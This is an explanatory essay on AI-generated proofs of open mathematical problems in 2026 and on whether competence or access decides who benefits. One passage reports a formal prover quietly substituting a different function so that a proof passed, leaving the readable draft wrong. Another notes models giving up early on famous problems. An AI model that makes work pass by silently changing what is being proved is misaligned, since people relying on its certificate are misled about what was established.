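Tao warned in February 2026 that a certificate can be "unsatisfactory or even worthless" if an AI produces it without a Lean expert's supervision. Amateurs working on Erdős problems have some protection because they can often take the formal statement from the Formal Conjectures project instead of asking a model to write one.

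A certificate also applies only to the Lean proof, not to the text that people read. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes an example. ChatGPT had drafted a proof that assumed a certain function never sends two different inputs to the same output. Aristotle produced a complete formal proof. The researchers noticed only afterwards that ChatGPT's assumption was false, and they could not understand how the formal proof had succeeded. When they translated the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics, they found that Aristotle had replaced the function with one that worked. The theorem was true, but anyone who had published ChatGPT's draft with the certificate would have published a wrong proof.

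These tools have improved quickly. In June 2026 *LeanMarathon* reported that after tens of hours Aristotle had failed to formalize the paper on 1196. In November the startup Axiom Math announced that it had formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that runs to tens of thousands of pages. Quanta Magazine reports that independent experts were satisfied with Axiom's work, and that the company found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process. If the public can use systems this good, an amateur with a correct proof will no longer need an expert to confirm the logic, but will still need to find out whether the result has already been published.

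### Papers that nobody has read

Few amateurs have someone like Barreto to help them. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that many people without much mathematical background now use AI to produce proofs they cannot verify. They ask the model to generate the proof, check it and write it up, and the text gets longer at each stage. He sees many more papers of 100 to 200 pages made this way, and says that no human has read a typical one or is going to.

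One reason is the low success rate. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that 1 to 2% of them succeeded, so a volunteer who read 100 unfiltered attempts would find one or two correct ones. The models have become much better since then, but they have also become much better at writing 200 pages that look plausible.

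A specialist can take days to find the mistake in a paper that the sender generated with AI in an afternoon. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician and one of the organizers of First Proof, told Castelvecchi that several editors of mathematics journals have "horror stories". Referees were already overstretched with papers written by people.

MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematics, has responded with a strict rule. Its help page, *What is this site’s policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence*, says that moderators will probably delete a post if they judge its mathematics to be AI-generated. The author also loses any reputation points the post earned, and repeat offenders risk suspension. The rule depends on where the mathematics came from, not on whether it is correct, so moderators would probably have deleted Price's proof of 1196 too.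 They can enforce the rule without reading 200 pages, but they have to guess whether a person or an AI wrote a post.

Bloom's website, by contrast, accepts AI-generated proofs and publishes advice on making them more credible, such as by formalizing them in Lean. This is more welcoming to people like Price, but it works only as long as enough knowledgeable people are willing to read the comments.

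Van Doorn is an amateur who adds little to this burden, because a referee who receives one of his papers at least knows that a person has understood it. He says AI deserves most of the credit for many of his recent papers because the ideas were not his. But when he gets an idea from a model, he works through it until he understands it, then simplifies and generalizes it. He considers current models much better at mathematics than he is, but still thinks his final proofs are simpler, more general and easier to read than ChatGPT's versions.

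### Hobbyists and laboratories

Until May 2026, amateurs did better on the Erdős problems than the companies that made the models. Bloom was surprised that most of the new results had come from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models, even though OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several startups were following his site and had stronger models in-house.

The type of problem may explain it. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until the website revived them, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. On problems like these, a slightly better model may matter less than having many people willing to try one question after another. Nobody knows how many of the hobbyists' attempts failed, since hobbyists, like companies, have little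 reason to announce failures.

Even the best amateur result, the solution to problem 1196, looks modest next to what came later. Adamczewski and Bloom name the unit distance conjecture and problems 146 and 183 as the famous problems that AI has settled, but not 1196. Hobbyists led until OpenAI announced the unit distance proof on 20 May.

It is less clear how amateurs have done since August. That month, Bloom chose 68 open Erdős problems for a test by Epoch AI, picking those that seemed to him hardest and most interesting. The public model GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. A hobbyist could repeat the test without mathematical training, but at up to $300 per problem, it might cost as much as $20,400.

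Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. Epoch AI separates its own attempts from everyone else's but does not say which outside solvers were amateurs, so the list doesn't show whether amateurs have kept up. However, a company that releases hundreds of proofs in a day leaves them fewer easy problems to find.

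Some of the experts they depend on are also losing interest. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, has stopped working on them because he sees no point now that AI can solve them. Tao, who vouched for the solution to 728 and helped write the paper on 1196, has stepped away from the Erdős problem community to get on with his own work.

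## How much human guidance the strongest results needed

The results that surpassed the hobbyists' came between July and December 2026, mostly from AI laboratories. Some needed only one prompt from a person, while a specialist worked with a model for about six weeks to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The table lists the results roughly from least guidance to most. Outsiders know much more about some of these searches than others because the companies published prompts for some results, costs for others, and failures for very few.

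| Result | What people did during the search | Computing | Failures disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle double cover conjecture, about graphs (July) | Wrote one prompt | Up to 64 agents, with an instruction to spend at least eight hours | None reported |
| Ten results (August) | Unclear, as OpenAI did not publish the prompts | At most about $2,000 each | None |
| 372 results (October) | For most, wrote one prompt | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro each, on average | About 3,600 other problems |
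| Navier–Stokes blowup with an outside force (September) | Moved agents between problems and shared findings among them | About 10,000 agents and 130 billion tokens | About 170 billion tokens on other problems that week |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | One mathematician guided the model for six weeks | Undisclosed | An attempt in August |
| Navier–Stokes blowup without a force (November) | Two mathematicians worked with models, after nearly a year on related equations | Not reported | Not reported |

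### The cycle double cover conjecture

On 10 July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public and announced that the model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture is about graphs, which are sets of dots joined by lines. It says that every graph has a collection of loops that together use each line exactly twice, except for graphs in which a single line is the only link between two parts, because a loop that crossed that line could not get back.

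If you can draw the graph on paper without lines crossing, a double cover is easy to find. Every line separates two regions (counting the outside as a region), so the boundaries of all the regions together include each line twice. The conjecture is that graphs you cannot draw this way also have a double cover.

Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, reports that eight loops are always enough. Each of the eight must be allowed to revisit a dot or to consist of several separate loops. Otherwise, a dot with nine lines would need nine loops, because it has 18 line-ends to cover and a loop that passes through it once covers only two.

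OpenAI published the prompt, in which staff told the model to divide the work among as many as 64 agents, not to dismiss the problem just because nobody had solved it, and to spend "at least 8 hours on this before even thinking of returning". Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described most of the prompt as scaffolding to make the model put in the effort.

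Encouragement helps because models often try to avoid a famous problem by citing the people who have failed at it. Price and Barreto had noticed the same habit in GPT-5.2. Even a capable model cannot find a proof that takes hours if it gives up after ten minutes. Encouragement adds no mathematics, but it keeps the model working long enough to have a chance. The 64 agents also help because agents that read each other's work catch some of the false proofs and invented references. If all 64 had worked for the full eight hours, this one prompt would have used 512 hours of model time.

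Effort was enough partly because the proof was not far out of reach. Noga Alon called it surprisingly short, and Howlett says it combines methods that people had already tried. Sutherland suspects that experts and students spend less time on problems with a reputation for difficulty, which can make the reputation self-fulfilling. He expects models to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems.

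### Ten results in August

Three weeks later OpenAI announced ten results from an unreleased version of its next model, Astra. OpenAI said the main result on each problem had not improved for at least a decade. It released Lean proofs, a paper describing the solutions, and a document in which the model reconstructed how it arrived at each proof. It did not release the prompts, so nobody outside the company can tell whether they contained hints.

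One of the ten problems came from the work of the quantum computing theorist Henry Yuen. It concerns a game in which two players who cannot communicate answer a referee's questions. If their best chance of winning one game is 90%, their chance of winning 100 separate games is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. But if the referee asks all the questions at once, the players can coordinate their answers across games and may do better. Ran Raz proved that their chance of winning every game still falls exponentially as the number of games grows. For players who share quantum entanglement, Yuen proved in 2016 only that it falls polynomially, which is much slower. The new proof shows that it falls exponentially for them too.

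In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) writes that he had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem a month earlier and that it had made little progress. Few people could have guided it better. This suggests that the newer model mattered more than any wording of the prompt could have, though he describes only one informal attempt.

The new proof starts where Yuen's 2016 paper stopped, so he had also contributed to it without being asked. The write-up disappointed him because it explained the routine setup at length and then introduced the crucial step as if it were obvious. He thought checking the calculations might take him an afternoon, and that even then he would not know why anyone would have thought of this approach.

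### The release of 6 October

In October OpenAI published papers on 372 open problems out of about 4,000 that it had posed to an unreleased model. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of them came from one prompt to one agent. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) has "almost all". Leech and colleagues give the breakdown as of 10 October:

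| | Share of the 372 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Fully solved | 63% | about 234 |
| Solved in special cases | 27% | about 100 |
| Complete Lean certificate | 42% | about 156 |
| Counterexample to a general claim | 21% | 78 |
| Repaired after release | 4% | 14 |
| Withdrawn | 1% | 3 |

More than a third of the 372 "results" are partial. Other counts of the release are larger because they are counts of different things. There are 722 papers, and Williams puts the number of significant results at 706.

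OpenAI had to withdraw or repair nearly 5% of the results within four days, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. More errors may turn up in the 58% without a complete certificate. Neal McBurnett (2026) describes in *After the heroes* how he downloaded all the Lean proofs and confirmed that they were internally consistent. He says he did not understand any of them, so his check could not establish whether the formal statements match the original problems.

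Some of the results also depend on one another. One paper settles whether an algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. The paper's 62-page proof relies on two other new papers from the same release, which nobody had confirmed by 10 October.

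The best-known general theorem in the release is the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Suppose that in a puzzle you must give each variable one of k colours, and each rule links two variables so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, you can find it quickly by trying each colour for one variable and following the rules. According to the conjecture, the problem becomes hard if even a few rules may fail. For any small ε and δ, there is a k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some colouring obeys at least 1 − ε of the rules from puzzles where no colouring obeys more than δ of them.

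The conjecture has a consequence for the problem of splitting the dots of a graph into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. An algorithm that Michel Goemans and David Williamson published in the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number. The proof of the conjecture implies that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless P = NP. If the standard procedure produced this proof, one prompt was enough to settle a question that specialists had worked on for 24 years.

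At least one result did not come from that procedure. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when s is greater than 1 and which mathematicians extend to complex values of s. According to the Riemann hypothesis, all the function's zeros in the strip where the real part of s is between 0 and 1 have real part 1/2. The model proved in 199 pages that none has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the theorem rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. Earlier proofs had ruled them out only in thin regions along the edges that get narrower farther up and down the strip.

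The zeros control how far the number of primes below x can stray from the standard estimate. The new theorem limits the error to roughly x^(7/8), whereas the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10¹⁶, those limits are about 10¹⁴ and 10⁸. Leech and colleagues infer that this proof took far more than three hours of computing. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the full hypothesis.

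### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes equations

People intervened more in the Navier–Stokes search, though apparently as managers rather than as mathematicians. The equations describe a fluid's velocity u and pressure p:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f and ∇·u = 0

Here ν is the viscosity, or internal friction, and f is any outside force, which Quanta Magazine explains could be gravity or a propeller. The second equation means the fluid does not compress. The question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. Mathematicians have sometimes used awkward forces to make fluids behave strangely, but the prize problem allows only smooth ones. OpenAI's agents proved that a smooth force can cause blowup, which is one of the accepted answers to the official problem.

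Awan (2026) describes the search in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. It had just trained a strong model, so it tried the model on all the problems still open. The agents worked in groups and could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Nearly 100 of them spent about 50 hours on a related question about the Euler equations, which have no viscosity term, and got a promising result.

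Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes. They also used Codex to collect the best intermediate results from each group and put them into later prompts. Shepherd (2026), in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI*, adds that the groups explored different variants of the problem. The agents had a proposed solution 88 hours after the start, and formalizing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

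The successful effort produced 2.7 million messages and used about 13 million tokens per agent, within the estimated range for a typical October result. OpenAI therefore used roughly as much computing as 10,000 October-sized attempts, all on one problem, and let the agents share what they found.

None of the interventions OpenAI disclosed was a mathematical idea. But the company had to notice that the Euler result was promising and decide to move other agents to it, and a user with one agent would have had no others to move.

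### The dispute over credit

The rumours concerned Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. According to Willison, they had worked on related problems with Claude and Codex for almost a year before their breakthrough on 15 August. They proved blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. When they heard that OpenAI knew of a major result, they contacted the company and learned that a team there was taking a similar approach to a related problem.

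Buckmaster had put drafts of the work into Codex, and he asked OpenAI whether its new model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. He says the company first told him that the model did not "look up" user data, and did not immediately answer the question about training. He did not accuse OpenAI of copying, and said he did not know what its model had done.

Buckmaster also objected to how OpenAI proposed to share the credit. He says Sébastien Bubeck suggested either that Buckmaster and Alpöge publish their Euler result before OpenAI released its own proof, or that Buckmaster write a paper presenting OpenAI's result.

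OpenAI denies using the work. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the company rejected all the allegations circulating when it announced the proof. Awan reports that, after an investigation, OpenAI ruled out that anything Buckmaster had typed into Codex over the previous two months had influenced its system, through training or otherwise. The company also said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the unpublished work. It maintains that it decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes because of its own Euler result, not the rumours.

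Two months covers the August breakthrough but not the earlier part of the project. Awan concludes that there is no basis to say OpenAI copied the research, and no public evidence contradicts the denial. If the denial is true, the agents found the mathematics without the pair's help. But even by OpenAI's account, news of other people's success prompted the search. Knowing that a famous problem has probably been solved is a real hint, because it means an attempt is worth the money.

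On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that blowup can happen with no external force (f = 0). This result is stronger than OpenAI's because zero counts as a smooth force and because the unforced case is the better-known question. They again relied heavily on AI, but they also had more than a year's experience with the equations. The two Navier–Stokes results can't be used to measure how much that experience helped, because the pair solved a harder problem and one of them works at Anthropic.

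### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a generalization to a family of related functions. It is the strongest result of the year and also one of the most closely guided. In an accompanying statement, Alpöge writes that he had planned since his student days to work on the problem decades later, and had tried to learn every tool that might be relevant.

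His starting point was a proof in OpenAI's October release about Siegel zeros, a type of zero that the hypothesis forbids. He recognized that the proof used a version of Stepanov's method, which mathematicians use to prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves. The method limits how many points of a certain kind a curve can have. Suppose there are N such points and you can build a nonzero polynomial of degree d that has a zero at each one. The polynomial has at most d zeros, so N ≤ d. If every zero is repeated m times, as the zero of (x − 1)ᵐ is, each counts m times, so N ≤ d/m, and a larger m gives a sharper bound.

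Checking that a zero is repeated involves differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. OpenAI's argument corresponded to m = 1. Alpöge had a simplified setting in which two quite different ideas worked together, and he guided the search towards a similar one for the real problem. This led him and Claude to theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain imitates one more repetition of the zeros.

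Claude then suggested making the chain √X lifts long for a sum over the whole numbers up to X, which is 1,000 lifts when X is a million. Alpöge chose this step to show other mathematicians how astonishing Claude's contribution was. He says Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and that he has little mastery of some of the theory the proof uses.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's timeline runs 41 days, from OpenAI's release on 6 October to 16 November. How much computing Alpöge used is unknown. Grey Enlightenment (2026) complains in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* that he does not discuss this, although it bears directly on what an individual could hope to do.

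The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that AI could not have found the proof alone. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), he stresses that Alpöge shaped the work over months rather than simply typing in the question. Alpöge's own account supports this, and as an Anthropic employee he had no commercial reason to play down what Claude did.

An attempt with much less guidance also provides some evidence. In August, Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis". It failed, but it raised the proven share of zeros on the middle line. But this was before OpenAI's October release, which gave Alpöge his starting point, and he may also have used a stronger model. Nobody has reported giving the November model only the October papers and the question, so Marcus may be right about what the model needed,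 but the August failure does not prove it.

People also had to work out what they had been given, because Alpöge released only Lean code. An ordinary written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he thought it inappropriate to post something so unreadable. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that the organizations behind Lean and Mathlib endorsed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after the announcement. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, in which all 175,187 files compiled, the theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and two independently written checking programs found no errors.

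Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a guide in the style of ordinary number theory. Its second version has 265 pages and still reduces the argument to 13 statements it does not prove. Kevin Buzzard said in late November, "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true". A shortened Lean proof existed by 25 November. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof.

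### What "one prompt" leaves out

Most of the October results took only a single typed prompt, but much more human work went into them. Somebody had to collect about 4,000 open problems and state each one precisely enough for a model to attempt it. Choosing the problems also took judgment. Alpöge credits the people at OpenAI with good taste in problems and names the Ehrhart conjecture as an example. The choice of problems also affects the success rate. Leech and colleagues contrast October's 9% with 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. OpenAI's models presumably did not get worse, so the gap probably reflects which problems were chosen.

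Someone also had to separate the correct proofs from the wrong ones. If the model had produced a supposed proof for every problem, a check that passed one wrong proof in ten would have let through nearly as many false results as genuine ones. OpenAI had withdrawn only three results by 10 October, so either the checking was much more accurate than that or the model often produced no proof. An amateur with one answer and no specialist to ask has to check it alone.

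The system depends on years of work by people who never appear in the prompt. They built and trained it, learned which instructions keep it from stopping early, or wrote the mathematics it draws on, as Yuen did. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, and Leech and colleagues found that only those ten came with their prompts. Outsiders cannot check whether the prompts for the other 362 contained hints, such as which of two possible answers to aim for.

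In 2025, Jang and Ryu had to guide ChatGPT for three days and throw out most of what it gave them. For most of the results published by October 2026, nobody seems to have guided the model once it had started. People still did the choosing, sorting and explaining.

### The odds for one favourite problem

OpenAI could spread its attempts over 4,000 problems and publish the ones that worked, but someone who cares about one particular problem doesn't have that option. If that problem is typical of the 4,000, one attempt with the same model has about a 9% chance of producing a publishable result. The chance of a full solution is about 6%, because only 63% of the results were complete.

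Ten independent attempts at 9% each would give about a 62% chance of at least one success, but the many failures of DeepMind's agent on the Erdős problems suggest that repetition often helps much less than that. A list of the problems that OpenAI's model failed on would let people avoid spending money on trying them again.

Leech and colleagues roughly estimate that a successful attempt costs $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much, OpenAI spent between $400,000 and $4 million in total, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each result it published. An individual working on a single problem pays only for their own attempts, but will most likely get nothing for the money.

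Asking a model for the odds beforehand is not much use either. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which Claude gave this kind of effort a 0.05% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days and called any figure above 0.5% badly miscalibrated, although Alpöge had already done it.

The 9% rate comes from prompts written for thousands of problems at once, so someone who has studied one problem for years might do better by telling the model which approaches have failed and where a new one might start. Alpöge's six weeks with Claude are the best example of what such guidance can achieve. But Yuen knew his problem just as well, and GPT-5.5 made little progress on it a month before a stronger model solved it.

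## Does competence or access decide who benefits?

Henry Yuen was short of access, because the model he could use was too weak for his problem. Liam Price was short of competence, because he could not tell whether his model's answer was right. People who think competence matters more can argue as follows:

1. Almost everyone can use the same public models.
2. A model's output is of little use until somebody has chosen a good problem, steered the work, checked the result and explained it.
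3. Only people with mathematical training do these things well.
4. So training, not access, decides who benefits.

Rafi and Schneier gave this view some support in August 2026, when they wrote that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". The autumn's results have made that judgement out of date for proving theorems. But the view doesn't depend on it, because a model that proves theorems better than any mathematician might still leave people a lot of work.

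### Four kinds of access

Almost anyone can use a strong public model, and most people can buy a subscription to one, but they can't buy a large computing budget or access to a model that its maker has not released. Getting anything out of a proof may also take access to experts who are willing to read it, which most people can't buy either.

Paying for a subscription is a burden for some mathematicians. In September and early October 2026, three graduate students at MIT surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, report that 62% of those who said how they paid for a subscription used their own money. Departments or universities paid for 23%, and advisers or research groups for 20% (people could give more than one answer). According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意*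 (2026), about 17% of the 268 spent $200 a month on ChatGPT Pro, or $2,400 a year, which is a lot on a student stipend.

It is still tiny compared with a laboratory's computing budget. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes, and its attempts on about 4,000 problems before the October release may have cost a similar amount.

Unreleased models produced most of the famous results, including the unit distance proof and everything in OpenAI's August and October releases. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI said an internal model had resolved Navier–Stokes and more than 100 other long-standing problems. OpenAI did not publish its large collection of solutions until 6 October, so in the meantime anyone working on a well-known open problem had reason to wonder whether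 a company had already solved it.

The independent group in the Crimson's headline is the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. It has nine members, all unpaid mathematicians, including Melanie Matchett Wood. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the group asks the laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use.

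A defender of the competence argument can reply that the laboratories have only a head start. GPT-6 Astra was unreleased on 1 August, but by October First Proof was testing it as a public model. A two-month wait hardly matters to someone who wants to understand a subject, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to be the first to prove a result. The laboratory can try its new model on every published list of open problems before anyone else can, which leaves later users only the problems it did not solve.

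Access to willing experts is the hardest to get. Price found them through Kevin Barreto, and OpenAI got nine well-known mathematicians to write a companion paper about its unit distance proof. A stranger is much less likely to find an expert willing to help. Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that he had counted 12 or 13 papers on the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, posted in algebraic geometry during September and October 2025. All but one were nonsense, and he judged from the style that language models had written them. He used to dismiss a nonsensical paper in ten seconds, but these took him several minutes each. If about one such paper in 13 is worth reading, a busy specialist can reasonably ignore the next one, and a correct proof by an unknown amateur will go unread too.

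### How much work a strong model leaves

By October 2026, the claim that raw model output needs a lot of human work was much weaker than a year earlier. Etingof and Gerovitch write in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that models can produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no help from a mathematician. Most of OpenAI's October results took a single prompt, and Lean can do much of the checking.

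A larger budget can even make up for poor judgement about which problems to try. OpenAI's success rate was 9% in October but 45% in an earlier announcement. If the choice of problems explains the difference, the earlier list needed about two attempts per result and the October list about eleven, so someone who chose problems badly would need about five times the budget to get as many theorems.

Money is a much poorer substitute for explanation. Brandenberger and colleagues quote a respondent who was working on a project when a fully AI-generated paper appeared on a closely related topic. The respondent needed to know what the paper proved but couldn't understand the statement of its main theorem. None of the human authors could explain it clearly, and the project had been stuck for several weeks.

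Defenders of the competence argument can fairly cite this case, because the work still needed doing. But the authors skipped it and still got a theorem and a paper, while a stranger lost several weeks as a result. Unexplained output may therefore be of little use to mathematics but still quite useful to whoever puts their name on it.

### Borrowed competence

Price benefited even though other people did most of the choosing, steering, checking and explaining for him. Those people were trained, so his case is consistent with the claim that somebody involved must be competent. But it counts against the stronger claim that the person who benefits must be the competent one. Price had a friend who could get experts to read his proof, which is a kind of access.

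Some people are also competent without having finished their formal training. Barreto was an undergraduate when he found the same formula as Will Sawin, and Wouter van Doorn never finished his master's degree. Both know a good deal of mathematics, so their cases are no evidence that a complete beginner could do as well, but they do suggest that holding a research post is a poor test of who can.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Could AI Help Mathematics Escape the Meritocracy Trap?* (2026), an anonymous mathematician in the United States draws on a book by Daniel Markovits. Markovits argues that rich families buy their children an education that gives them real skills, and that the children then win competitions that look fair. The mathematician sees a related problem in mathematics. If unequal opportunities make some people better at it, a contest that rewards only competence still rewards earlier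 access.

AI could widen that gap or narrow it. Some survey respondents said that a model answers questions they would otherwise have saved for their adviser, which should help most where advisers are scarce. Others thought the tools were making them worse mathematicians. One routinely asked AI to explain arguments step by step, and found that each time they avoided working through the difficulty themselves, it was harder to manage alone the next time. Another got stuck less often but had missed obvious ideas, because it is hard to keep looking for a sixth idea after reading five from a model.

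Students may also lose problems they would have learned from. One of OpenAI's August results was a lower bound on the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant. A commenter named Robert complained on Scott Aaronson's blog that the proof used a standard method from the 1980s and would have made a great student project. Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, replied that if the proof was so routine, it was strange that the bound for such a famous problem had been stuck for decades. Even if Robert is wrong about this example, he may be right in general, because if a student could solve a problem in a year, a model is likely to solve it first.

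### Why a necessary condition need not be the deciding one

Trained people differ in how much computing they can afford. Training therefore would not necessarily decide who benefits, even if everybody could use the same models and the output needed a lot of work that only trained people could do.

As a rough illustration, we can treat the number of correct results as the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate, and assume that a specialist's guidance raises that rate from 2% to 10%.

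| User | Attempts | Success rate | Expected correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner with a subscription | 10 | 2% | 0.2 |
| Specialist with a subscription | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Beginner with a laboratory's budget | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Specialist with a laboratory's budget | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |

Competence decides which of two people with the same subscription benefits more, whereas budget decides between two specialists. Much of the disagreement about competence and access may arise because people are comparing different groups. Most ChatGPT users have never studied advanced mathematics, but nearly everyone in a mathematics department has.

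The beginner with the large budget still has to find the 20 correct proofs among 1,000 attempts. A reliable formal check could identify them, so as checking improves, success depends more on budget and less on training.

Real cases seldom separate competence from access. *Frontier models, transparency and trust* (Hammersley, 2026) makes this point about the Jacobian counterexample, since Alpöge had both a doctorate in mathematics and Anthropic's best models. A better case for competence is a result on shadow tomography that Aaronson reported in August. It concerns how many copies of an unknown quantum state you need to estimate the results of m different measurements, each to within ε. Chen, O'Donnell, Pelecanos and Wright showed that a number proportional to (log m)√(log d)/ε³ is enough, where d is the dimension of the state. This is within a factor of about √(log d)/ε of the best known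 lower bound. They say that ChatGPT 5.6-Sol-Pro generated the main ideas. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public, so many other people could have asked the same question, but nobody knows whether someone without training would have got the same ideas or recognized them.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

Researchers could test whether competence or access decides who benefits by giving experts and beginners the same model, problems and amount of time. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on research mathematics. The closest is the formalization study by Collins and colleagues, but only one of its participants was anything like a beginner. Litt's complaint about the lack of careful tests still applies to this question.

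One reason may be that open problems are a very inefficient way to measure the difference. Say that beginners solve 2% of them with a model's help and experts 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, you would need about 1,100 attempts in each group:

7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

Questions like First Proof's, which mathematicians have solved but not published, would work much better. GPT-6 Astra got seven out of ten right without help. If beginners using it also got 70% right and experts got 90%, about 60 attempts per group would be enough to detect the difference. Researchers should also record which answers each person believed, because seven right answers are much less useful to a beginner who can't tell which seven are right than to an expert who can.

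Studies of other kinds of work don't settle the matter. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied about 5,000 customer support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved 14% more issues per hour on average, but the newest and least skilled gained 34% while the most experienced gained very little. In a 2023 experiment on professional writing, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang also found that the weaker writers improved most. But Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. That trial did not compare novices with experts, and the models it used are now more than a year old. Perhaps novices gain most when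 they can quickly see whether the advice worked, as a support agent can when the customer's problem goes away. If so, a beginner should gain more from AI when it produces a Lean certificate for a clearly stated problem than when it produces 100 pages of ordinary proof.

### A theorem, credit, understanding or a career

"Benefit" can also mean several things, and the answer is not the same for all of them.

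Access to a strong model now matters most for producing a true theorem. A laboratory with a strong unreleased model can produce more new theorems than any mathematics department, and its staff don't need to be specialists in each subject. Once a theorem is public, though, anyone who can follow it can use it. Bloom and his colleagues had no part in building OpenAI's model, but they used the idea in its unit distance proof to disprove the sum-product conjecture for real numbers.

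Credit depends heavily on who proves a result first, so a head start is worth more. Price has a paper with Terence Tao, and OpenAI's unit distance paper names only "OpenAI" as its author. Some survey respondents had already lost credit to people whose main advantage was that they had asked a model. One laboratory group that had decided to solve its problems mostly without AI showed some unfinished work to a visiting graduate student, who later sent the head of the laboratory an AI-generated proof of one of the problems. Another respondent had lost a moderate result to a group using AI, but had also written up several proofs that AI had discovered. The respondent said those papers looked good on a CV but were nothing to be proud of.

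The argument that competence decides who benefits is strongest when the benefit is understanding, because a subscription does not supply that directly. Van Doorn gains understanding by simplifying and generalizing what a model gives him. He told Quanta Magazine that he does mathematics because he likes doing it, just as someone who likes playing the piano would not hire a machine to play it better. He used to struggle with problems alone in his room, but now people write to ask if he would like to work on an idea with them.

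What a person wants from mathematics can matter as much as training or access. Noga Alon is far more accomplished than van Doorn, but he has given up on Erdős problems now that AI can solve them. Although he is as capable as ever, part of the reward was apparently settling a question that would otherwise have stayed open, and AI can take that away. Van Doorn's pleasure in thinking about numbers doesn't depend on being the first to solve a problem.

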